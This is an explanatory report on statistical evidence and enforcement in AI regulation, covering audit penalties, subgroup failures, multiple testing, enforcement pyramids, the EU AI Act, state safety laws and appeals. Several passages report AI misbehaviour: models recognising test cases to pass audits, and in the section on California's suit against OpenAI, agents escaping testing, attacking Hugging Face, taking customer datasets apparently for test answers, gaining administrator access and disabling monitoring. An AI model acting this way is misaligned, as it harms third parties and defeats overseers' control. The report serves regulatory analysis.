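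The regulator sets the penalty by multiplying the average score by a sum of money. If a certificate is worth $10 million to the developer, the false declaration raises its expected gain by about $4.6 million and its score by 0.18, so the multiplier must be more than about $25 million to make it unprofitable. Slight exaggeration remains profitable under any finite multiplier, because halving a small misstatement roughly halves the gain but quarters the extra penalty. The penalty therefore limits how much excess failure a declaration can hide, but a developer can still profit from hiding a small amount.

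In deVadoss's simulation of 500 developers, each with eight kinds of use, only 2% declared truthfully when there was no penalty, and developers over the limit passed 46% of the time. Their pass rate fell to 1.2% when the penalty was five times the certificate's value, and to 0.2% when it was ten times, the same rate as if every developer had declared truthfully.

As written, the formula would be expensive for honest developers too. In the example, a truthful developer still scores 0.48, so at $25 million per point it would owe $12 million for a certificate worth $10 million. The regulator can fix this by charging only for the part of the score above what a perfect declaration would have received. It can calculate that score from the uses it observed, and the incentive to be truthful stays the same.

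Finding out how a model is used is a harder problem. deVadoss expects cloud platforms and app stores to supply usage records, but many AI developers run their own services, so the regulator might depend on logs kept by the company it is checking. The penalty is also the same for a lie as for an honest forecast that turned out wrong. For example, doctors may start using a model that proves unexpectedly good at medicine. The regulator could let developers amend a declaration when use shifts, provided that the amendment leads to a new test. A sealed audit needs no declaration, because its sample already has the real mix of uses.

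### Averages and failing groups

An audit can miss a serious problem even when it tests a truthful mix of uses. In another of deVadoss's simulations, 1% of uses fail 15% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time. The average failure rate is 2.1%, which is within the limit, so the model passes a 400-trial audit 85% of the time. With 1,600 trials it almost always passes, because more trials measure the average more precisely.

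About four of 400 random trials come from the failing group. Even if that group fails 15% of the time, there is a 52% chance that all four trials succeed. deVadoss calculates that an auditor needs 312 trials from a sound group alone to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within the limit. If she sampled uses in proportion to how often they occur, she would need about 31,200 trials to get those 312. If she can identify the group in advance, she can pick its cases directly and run only the 312 extra trials.

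Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a working system that used a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. It would therefore pass a rule that required 83% accuracy on average but fail one that required 83% in every category.

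Such a pass is not a missed violation if the rule limits only the average. It can be one if the rule is meant to protect every group, but that kind of rule has to name the groups before testing starts, because anyone who divides the results into enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

### Twenty checks on one company

Suppose an auditor makes 20 independent checks on a developer that complies with every rule, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance that none of the checks raises an alarm is 0.95^20, or 36%, so she has a 64% chance of falsely accusing the developer of at least one violation.

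The average number of false accusations stays the same even if the checks aren't independent, although the 64% figure changes. Twenty checks at the 5% level produce an average of one false accusation per compliant developer, or twelve per round of audits in an industry of twelve compliant developers. An auditor who reports only "one violation found at the 5% level", without saying that she ran 20 checks, badly misleads the regulator about the strength of the evidence.

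The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks at 0.25% each, the chance of any false accusation falls back to 5%, but the audit misses more violations. In a 400-trial check against the 5% failure limit, the auditor would need 34 failures instead of 28 to report a violation. Her chance of catching a model that really fails 8% of the time would drop from 79% to 38%. Keeping only the few most important checks may therefore protect developers while weakening detection less than tightening all 20 would.

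Repeated attempts also help a violator pass, as in the earlier 400-trial audits, and evaluation awareness makes this problem worse. The model in the table that fails 6% of the time and recognises half the test cases would pass about one audit in eleven, but with ten attempts it would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. The regulator therefore has to know about every attempt, including audits that a developer commissioned but never published, as some New York employers did.

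### Error budgets for repeated audits

An honest developer may need many audits too, because each new version of a model needs its own. The strict budget described earlier, which halves the error allowance at each new audit, caps the chance of ever wrongly passing a model. But the allowances soon become so small that a model must complete 400 trials without a failure to pass. A good model with a 2% failure rate has about a 0.03% chance of doing so. In deVadoss's simulation of 24 successive audits, hardly any acceptable version passed after the fifteenth.

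Alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, lets a developer regain error allowance by passing audits. Suppose its balance is 0.05 and the next audit uses an error allowance of 0.025. The balance rises by up to 0.05 if the model passes and falls by 0.025/0.975, or about 0.026, if it doesn't. A developer can continue indefinitely if its models keep passing, but repeated failures use up the balance. The method limits, roughly, the share of passes that are wrong, rather than the chance that even one is wrong.

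The table adds alpha-investing to the earlier comparison. Each simulated version had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly at the 5% limit, which deVadoss counts as unacceptable.

| Method | At least one wrong pass in 24 audits | Share of passes that were wrong | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict budget | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
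| Fresh 5% allowance each time | 23% | 2% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 3% | 92% |

Alpha-investing did slightly worse here on every measure than giving each version a fresh allowance. Its value is in protecting against developers that rarely comply, and most of the versions in this simulation were good. If all 24 versions had been exactly at the limit, every pass would have been wrong. With a fresh allowance each time, about 58% of such series would include at least one pass. Alpha-investing would keep that chance at or below 5%, because it limits the share of passes that are wrong, and when there are no correct passes, this also limits the number of wrong ones.

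If one wrong pass could be catastrophic, the regulator should use the strict budget and pay for larger audits so that good models can still pass. For routine renewals of low-risk products, alpha-investing is more sensible. The choice of method hardly matters when violators are far over the limit. In a version of the simulation where unacceptable models failed 8% of the time, all three methods almost never passed one, and the strict budget only made good models less likely to pass.

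The budget also has to cover all of a developer's products together. If each product had its own budget, a developer with many products would have many chances of a wrong pass. deVadoss shows that the regulator can set one total and let the developer divide it among products without weakening the guarantee.

### Searching for weak spots

An anytime-valid test, such as the betting test described earlier, keeps its stated error rate within one audit however often the auditor looks at the results. If a developer resubmits an unchanged model, the auditor can continue betting with the money she had left from the last round, so the extra attempt gives the developer no advantage. A new version is a new claim, so the regulator still needs to limit the total chance of error across versions.

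Zhou and colleagues extend the method to an auditor who doesn't know where a model is weak. Before each case, she chooses which group to bet against, using everything she has seen so far. If every group above a minimum size meets the standard, she can't make money on average, however she chooses. With a 5% error allowance, she can therefore switch groups as often as she likes and report a failure once she has turned $1 into $20. She doesn't need a separate correction for each group.

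When Zhou and colleagues audited the clinical-notes system this way, their automated auditor came to focus on the categories with low accuracy. In simulations with a weakness planted in a model's chemistry answers, an auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove a failure in 15 to 25 cases, while one who had to find it first needed more. Because the auditor seeks out hard cases, the results can't show that a model's average is over a limit, so a regulator with a rule about averages needs a random sample. The method suits rules that protect every sizeable group.

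Passing a model takes longer than failing it, because the auditor needs a fair chance to find the weak spot. She sets a minimum number of cases in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that before she reaches it, no valid test can pass a sound model more often than the error allowance, so early passes are rare. A larger minimum makes the audit more thorough.

Even then, a pass depends on how well the auditor searched. In the simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often passed models that had a planted weakness. Their error rates were correct because the test checks only whether the auditor's own strategy would find a failing group, and these auditors' strategies would not. A pass shows that a model is sound throughout only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. A certificate should therefore state the error rate, how the auditor searched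 and how many cases she tried.

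## From finding to penalty: the evidence required at each step

When an audit finds that a developer may have broken a rule, the regulator chooses how to respond. It can ask the developer for information, run more tests, order a correction, publish the finding, impose a fine or restrict the model's sale. A mistaken request for information does far less harm than a mistaken fine, so it should require less evidence.

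The cost-based threshold can be calculated separately for each step from the harm of taking the step against a developer that complied and the harm of not taking it against one that didn't. The table uses invented figures and assumes that not acting against a violator costs $10 million at each step.

| Step | Harm if the developer complied | Probability of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | $0.2 million | 2% |
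| Further testing | $1 million | 9% |
| Corrective order | $5 million | 33% |
| Public finding | $20 million | 67% |
| Fine | $90 million | 90% |

The harm of a wrongful fine includes the loss of lawful projects that other developers would abandon. The thresholds in the first two rows are slightly too low, because a request or a test prevents harm only if it uncovers something. If only half of the requests sent to violators led to a correction, the threshold for a request would be about 4%. The table omits market restrictions because their threshold depends almost entirely on how dangerous the model is, and it ranged from 2% to 95% in the earlier example.

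At a 5% base rate, if an audit has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, about 30% of its accusations are true. On these figures, an accusation justifies a request and more testing, but not quite a corrective order.

A regulator can usually take reversible steps on weaker evidence because it can correct a mistake before it does much damage. An unnecessary request for information takes some staff time and ends when the developer replies. A regulator can refund a wrongful fine, but the customers who left because of it may not come back.

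The length of a pause doesn't by itself change the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose pausing a compliant model costs $2 million a day, and a violator's model does $8 million of harm a day. The threshold for a pause is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, whether it lasts ten days or a year, because both amounts grow in proportion to its length. The threshold is lower when a temporary pause can prevent permanent harm. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall, a ten-day delay still costs $20 million but might prevent a $1 billion loss. A 2% chance of a violation is then enough to justify the delay, provided the regulator can use the ten days to find out whether the model complies.

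American judges do something similar when they decide whether to stop a defendant's conduct before trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote the test as a formula. The court should grant the order if

P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H_p is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if it wrongly grants one. This is the cost-based threshold with different letters. A colleague dissented from the attempt to turn the judgement into algebra, and judges rarely have reliable numbers to put into it. Still, it lets a court act on a claim it thinks will probably fail, if waiting would be much worse than a mistaken order.

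### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known scheme for ordering sanctions is the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. Its levels, from base to top, are persuasion, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up when a company won't cooperate and comes back down when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to stay near the base, but only if companies believed that the regulator was able and willing to use the sanctions at the top.

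In the pyramid, the regulator escalates based on how the company responds, while under the cost-based rule it escalates as the evidence gets stronger. The two usually lead to the same decision, since the early steps produce evidence, but a refusal to cooperate is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 60% of violators would refuse a request for internal records, as would 30% of compliant developers because they worry about trade secrets or lawsuits. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of violation from 30% to 46%. In the table, that would justify a corrective order but not a public finding. The regulator can still penalise the refusal itself if the law required an answer.

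Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that climbing one step at a time may be wrong when the risk is catastrophic, and that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. The weights example is such a case, because a warning letter is useless if the model is public by the time the developer answers it.

### When the investigation is the punishment

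An information request may burden a compliant developer more than the table assumes. In *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), the political scientist Malcolm Feeley studied a lower criminal court in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that for many defendants the lost wages, legal fees and wasted days were worse than the sentence. A large AI developer can afford lawyers, but an investigation can still delay a release or frighten customers.

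Publicity can cost a company more than the official penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial regulators that kept cases secret until they imposed a penalty. This secrecy makes the effect of the announcement easier to isolate. Companies' reputational losses, measured by share prices, were nearly nine times the fines. If a fine of $2 million brings a further loss of $18 million, a regulator that counts only the $2 million will set its threshold far too low.

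The same study found these losses when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but not when it harmed third parties. The victims of a cyberattack that uses AI may never have dealt with the developer. A company might therefore lose a lot from publicity about misleading its users but almost nothing from publicity about endangering strangers, so a regulator can't rely on publicity to replace fines when strangers are endangered.

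Accusers outside government can also cause this harm. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The accusation became public without any regulator having to meet a standard of proof.

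A regulator could keep its inquiries confidential until it reaches a finding, as British regulators did, but users would stay exposed in the meantime. A better compromise for AI may be to publish the facts people need to protect themselves, such as which system an agent broke into, without yet saying that the developer broke the law. Sending the same questions to every large developer also reduces the stigma of receiving them.

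### Two tests before an accusation

Before taking a step that could harm a developer, the regulator can test again. Suppose two independent tests each have 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, and the regulator accuses a developer only if both flag a violation. Both tests will flag a violator 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a compliant developer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

In the earlier example of 2,000 audits at a 5% base rate, the first test flags 80 violators and 190 compliant developers. The regulator gives only those 270 the second test, which flags 64 of the violators and 19 of the compliant developers again. Of the resulting 83 accusations, 77% are true, compared with 30% after one test. The second test also misses 16 violators that the first test caught.

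The gain shrinks if the tests share a grader or prompts, because their errors are then correlated. The table shows the effect of increasing correlation, assuming it is the same for violators and compliant developers.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Chance that the second test repeats a false flag | True accusations | False accusations | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64 | 19 | 77% |
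| 0.1 | 19% | 66 | 36 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 68 | 62 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 72 | 105 | 41% |
| 1 | 100% | 80 | 190 | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of false accusations. If the correlation were 0.5, a regulator that assumed independence would believe that 77% of its accusations were true, but most would be false.

Buying a grader from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Most of the test questions were exam-style, so the correlation between graders' errors in an audit could be higher or lower.

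Sharing is also a problem when the grader is built on the same model as the system it checks. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models this for contracts in which a provider pays if an AI system's work fails. The client can collect only if someone establishes the failure, which happens with probability

θ × (1 − ξ × κ)

Here θ is the chance of establishing a failure with an unrelated checker, ξ is how much the checker and the system rely on the same base model, and κ is the share of errors that such models have in common. If θ is 80%, and the checker and the system share a base model completely and have half of their errors in common, the chance of establishing a failure falls to 40%. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated these values instead of measuring them in audits, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. A second test should therefore use a different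 kind of evidence where possible. If the first test was a set of prompts with an automated grader, the second could be a human review of incident logs.

More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. After two positive tests, the probability of a violation is 77%, which is too low for the fine in the first table. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $7.7 million (77% of $10 million). A third independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 96% if positive, which is enough for a fine, and lower it to 43% if negative. Even allowing for errors in the third test, it would reduce the expected cost to $3.6 million, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to about $4.1 million for it.

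### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the existing law closest to an enforcement pyramid for AI developers. Its obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Four of its articles set out the enforcement steps.

The Commission needs the least evidence to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may ask for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", and it doesn't have to suspect a violation first. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

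If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, may test the model. Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* summary says the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

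Corrective measures come next. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but for these measures the text requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the most damaging measure has the vaguest evidential test, though a court would probably take "necessary" to demand more for a recall. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission can make commitments offered there binding, so it can fix a problem without proving a violation.

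Fines are in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For one with less than €500 million, the €15 million figure is the higher. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently did any of the following:

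- infringed the Act's relevant provisions
- failed to comply with an information request, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a requested measure
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Because a fine requires fault, a test result is not enough to justify one. Suppose testing makes it 90% probable that a provider's safeguards fell short, and there is an 80% chance that the provider was negligent if they did. The probability of a finable infringement is then 72%.

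A refusal is much easier to prove than a breach of a safety obligation, since the Commission needs only its request, the missing reply and evidence of fault. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request can be fined even if no other violation is proven. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking a safety obligation. This is sensible, because a guilty developer would conceal evidence if the fine for doing so were much lower.

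None of the four articles states an acceptable error rate or a standard of proof. In competition cases, where the Commission also bases fines on turnover, EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt. They may well apply the same approach to AI, but that wouldn't determine how many trials an auditor should run. The Act requires the Commission to adopt more detailed procedural rules, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that covers both evaluations and fines. Those rules would be a natural place to require a measured false-positive rate for every test used to support a fine.

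The Commission has so far stayed near the base of the pyramid. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These tips will come from an unrepresentative set of companies, but they may justify a request at the 2% or 4% threshold.

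Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It isn't clear that the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory experiment in which a model gets out onto the internet doesn't fit neatly into either category. Better evidence about what the agents did can't settle whether the Act applied to them.

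The unit that will enforce the rules had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, the Commission may find it easier to punish refusals and missing documents than to run repeated independent tests.

### California's and New York's safety laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). Its main duties, summarised by Faegre Drinker (2025), began on 1 January 2026. Large developers must report how they build safety standards into their technology and whether a model might cause a catastrophe, for example by putting 50 people's lives in danger or doing $1 billion of damage.

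A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own published safety framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so a developer isn't penalized just because its risk estimate turns out to be wrong.

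New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to make required reports or makes false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature originally passed.

| Law | What can trigger a penalty | Maximum | Error rate stated | Standard of proof stated |
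|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent infringement, including a refusal of information, measures or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | No |
| SB 53 | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Missing reports, false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |

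Because the state laws name no standard, a court would ordinarily use the balance of probabilities, the default in civil cases. A 50% threshold is easier to defend for a $1 million penalty than for one of several hundred million, since a mistaken small fine does less harm. But a small fine deters less. If skipping a required test saves $10 million, a single $1 million penalty won't stop a developer that considers only money, even if it is certain to be caught. These laws provide the milder sanctions at the bottom of an enforcement pyramid but few of the severe ones at the top.

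Because New York sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, a mistaken first finding can also increase the penalty for a later one. If two findings are each 90% likely to be correct and their errors are independent, the chance that both are correct is 81%. A regulator should therefore recheck the old finding before using it to triple a new penalty, particularly if the developer settled the first case without contesting it.

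A charge that a developer broke its own framework is harder to prove than a charge that a report is missing, because someone has to decide what the framework promised. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex was of the first kind.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, using older and broader laws than SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights the public shares. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

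The state's main accusations are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them securely.

The evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes mostly from records and admissions and depends little on benchmark scores. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently to get answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days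 later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that its agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The figure of 80 has no denominator, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI loses control of its agents or whether its rate is worse than other developers', but the state doesn't need a rate to prove that incidents happened. The gap between 27 and 80 would prove deception only if the state also showed that OpenAI had a duty to disclose the other incidents or had implied that its list was complete.

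Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's own safety research: a disclosure in October that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These are better evidence that OpenAI knew about a risk than that its precautions were unreasonable.

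Since OpenAI itself announced the attack, a court can be nearly certain that it happened. The dispute is about what follows legally, and no error rate is available for that question. The nuisance claim, for example, requires the state to connect an attack on one company to a right shared by the public, so a court could accept every log entry and still reject the claim.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If every developer's agents escape, that could help either side, because it may mean that no affordable precaution would have prevented it or that the whole industry is careless. To decide which, a court needs evidence about what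 precautions were available in July and what they would have cost.

The two sides also disagree about cooperation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued about seven weeks later. The complaint says OpenAI had replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, the state escalated much as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise. But OpenAI faces eight other state lawsuits over harm from its chatbot, so it also has innocent reasons to be careful about what it hands over.

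California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants court orders to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance. The civil penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But in a 1973 false-advertising case, *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, California's supreme court counted the people misled instead of the statements made. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted the same way, the maximum for both defendants together would be $500 million.

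The remedies also differ in how much harm they would do if the state is wrong. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI's August statement that it was already creating more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. An order to continue these measures would burden the company little if it had broken no law, and could prevent another attack. Under the cost-based rule, it could therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a $500 million penalty. At trial, though, the balance of probabilities ordinarily applies to both, so a judge who is only moderately confident can reflect that mainly in the choice and size of the remedy.

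A court can accept weaker evidence when the state asks for a temporary order before trial. California's supreme court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that a government seeking to stop a violation of a law that provides for such orders must show a reasonable probability of winning. The judge then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, but the defendant can rebut this.

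The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, but the state's public statements have already begun to affect the company's customers, and no court order will undo that effect if the state loses. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta referred to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments" when he announced the suit. A week later, he wrote in his newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

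The case could also change what other developers disclose. Much of the state's evidence exists because OpenAI investigated itself and published or admitted the results, and a rival might respond by writing less down. Suppose that reporting an incident always brings a $2 million penalty, while a developer that hides one is caught 20% of the time. Hiding is then cheaper on average if the penalty for a concealed incident is below $10 million. A legislature that wants honest reports would have to raise the penalty for concealment, lower it for prompt disclosure, or give inspectors enough access to catch more concealed incidents.

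## Appeals, retests and the correction of wrong findings

A developer that disputes an audit finding can ask someone else to review it. The review is like a second test with its own error rates, but normally only accused developers take it.

Suppose a regulator audits 2,000 developers, 5% of whom are violators, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It accuses 80 of the 100 violators and 95 of the 1,900 compliant developers, so 46% of its accusations are true. All 175 accused developers appeal. If 80% of the wrongly accused and 10% of the rightly accused win, 72 true accusations and 19 false ones remain. The appeals cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% and sensitivity from 80% to 72%, and they raise the share of accusations that are true from 46% to 79%.

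These appeals correct 76 false accusations and let eight violators escape. Leaving aside the cost of hearing them, they do more good than harm unless a missed violation is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false accusation. They don't improve deterrence, because sensitivity minus the false-positive rate falls from 75 percentage points to 71.

The benefit also depends on who appeals.

| Who appeals | True accusations left | False accusations left | Share true |
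|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| Only the wrongly accused | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| Everyone | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| 7% of each group | 79 | 90 | 47% |
| Only the rightly accused | 72 | 95 | 43% |

### Who has a reason to appeal

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives the standard economic argument for appeals. The losing side often knows whether the decision was wrong, and an appeals court can use that knowledge to correct errors at low cost. Making first trials more accurate costs money in every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases brought to it. The argument requires the wrongly accused to be more likely to appeal than the rightly accused. In Shavell's model they are, because their appeals are more likely to succeed.

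Suppose that overturning a finding is worth $10 million to a developer and an appeal costs $2 million. With the chances of winning given above, a wrongly accused developer can expect $8 million from an appeal, so it goes ahead. A violator can expect only $1 million, so it accepts the finding. In general, the two groups separate when

r × g < c < q × g

where g is the value of winning, c is the cost of appealing, and q and r are the chances of winning for the wrongly and the rightly accused. If c falls outside this range, the state can move it inside by charging a fee or paying a subsidy.

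This argument is weaker for rich firms. If a finding would cost a developer $100 million in lost customers and delayed releases, a 10% chance of overturning it is worth $10 million, so the developer appeals even when it knows it broke the rule. A flat fee of just over $8 million would prevent that appeal, but it would also keep a small developer from appealing a wrong finding that would cost it $5 million.

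A better fee would be a deposit of 10% of the amount at stake, refunded if the appeal succeeds. The large violator would lose its $10 million deposit nine times out of ten, so appealing would cost it more than it could expect to gain. The small developer would deposit $0.5 million, probably recover it, and gain about $1.9 million on average. However, the regulator would have to estimate the amount at stake, which includes damage to the developer's reputation as well as the fine.

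Another solution is to screen appeals by their merits. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concludes that the process should exclude appeals whose initial chance of success is below a certain threshold. If the chance is moderate, the appeals court should first decide whether to take the case. A rich firm can't pay to get past this screen, but screeners will sometimes reject an appeal from a developer that was right.

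Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), objects that the separation would not last. If only the wrongly accused appeal, a rational judge should reverse every decision without examining it, and violators would then appeal too. Shavell answers that judges should decide on the trial evidence alone and infer nothing from the appeal itself, but Schwartz doubts that rational judges would do this. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell maintains that the criticism isn't a problem for the model. The objection is weaker for a technical retest, because the reviewer can follow a scoring rule that the regulator fixed in advance. The regulator can also mix in findings that nobody appealed, so that the reviewer doesn't know which are in dispute.

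*Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) shows that appeals can also change how carefully the first auditor works. Suppose an auditor counts the harm from an uncorrected mistake as a loss of 10 points and the embarrassment of a reversal as a loss of 4. Without appeals, she loses 10 points per mistake. If appeals correct 80% of mistakes, she loses 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points per mistake on average, so she has about half as much reason to be careful. If she counted a reversal as a loss of 15 points, the average would be 14, and she would take more care than she would without appeals. A regulator can encourage auditors to take more care by publishing how often reviewers overturn each one's findings.

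In the 2,000 audits, carelessness would have to raise the false-positive rate before appeal from 5% to 25% for compliant developers to lose the whole benefit of appeals. But many more of them would be paying for lawyers long before the rate reached 25%.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Appeals and retests don't help people who don't know they have been accused. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer program called MiDAS to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes how it worked, taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for the first half of a quarter and truthfully reported no income in the second half would therefore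 appear to have lied.

The program then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, without giving the reason for the suspicion. Many of these accounts were dormant, because MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years. If the person did not reply within ten days, the program found that they had committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefits in question and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

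According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the accused could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. But a finding became final if nobody protested within 30 days. The court gave two supervisors immunity from the lawsuit, partly because the evidence showed that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices before it took any of their money.

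Only about 7% of the accusations went to appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that nobody had appealed. When the agency reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in total. Those who did appeal could face a long wait. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

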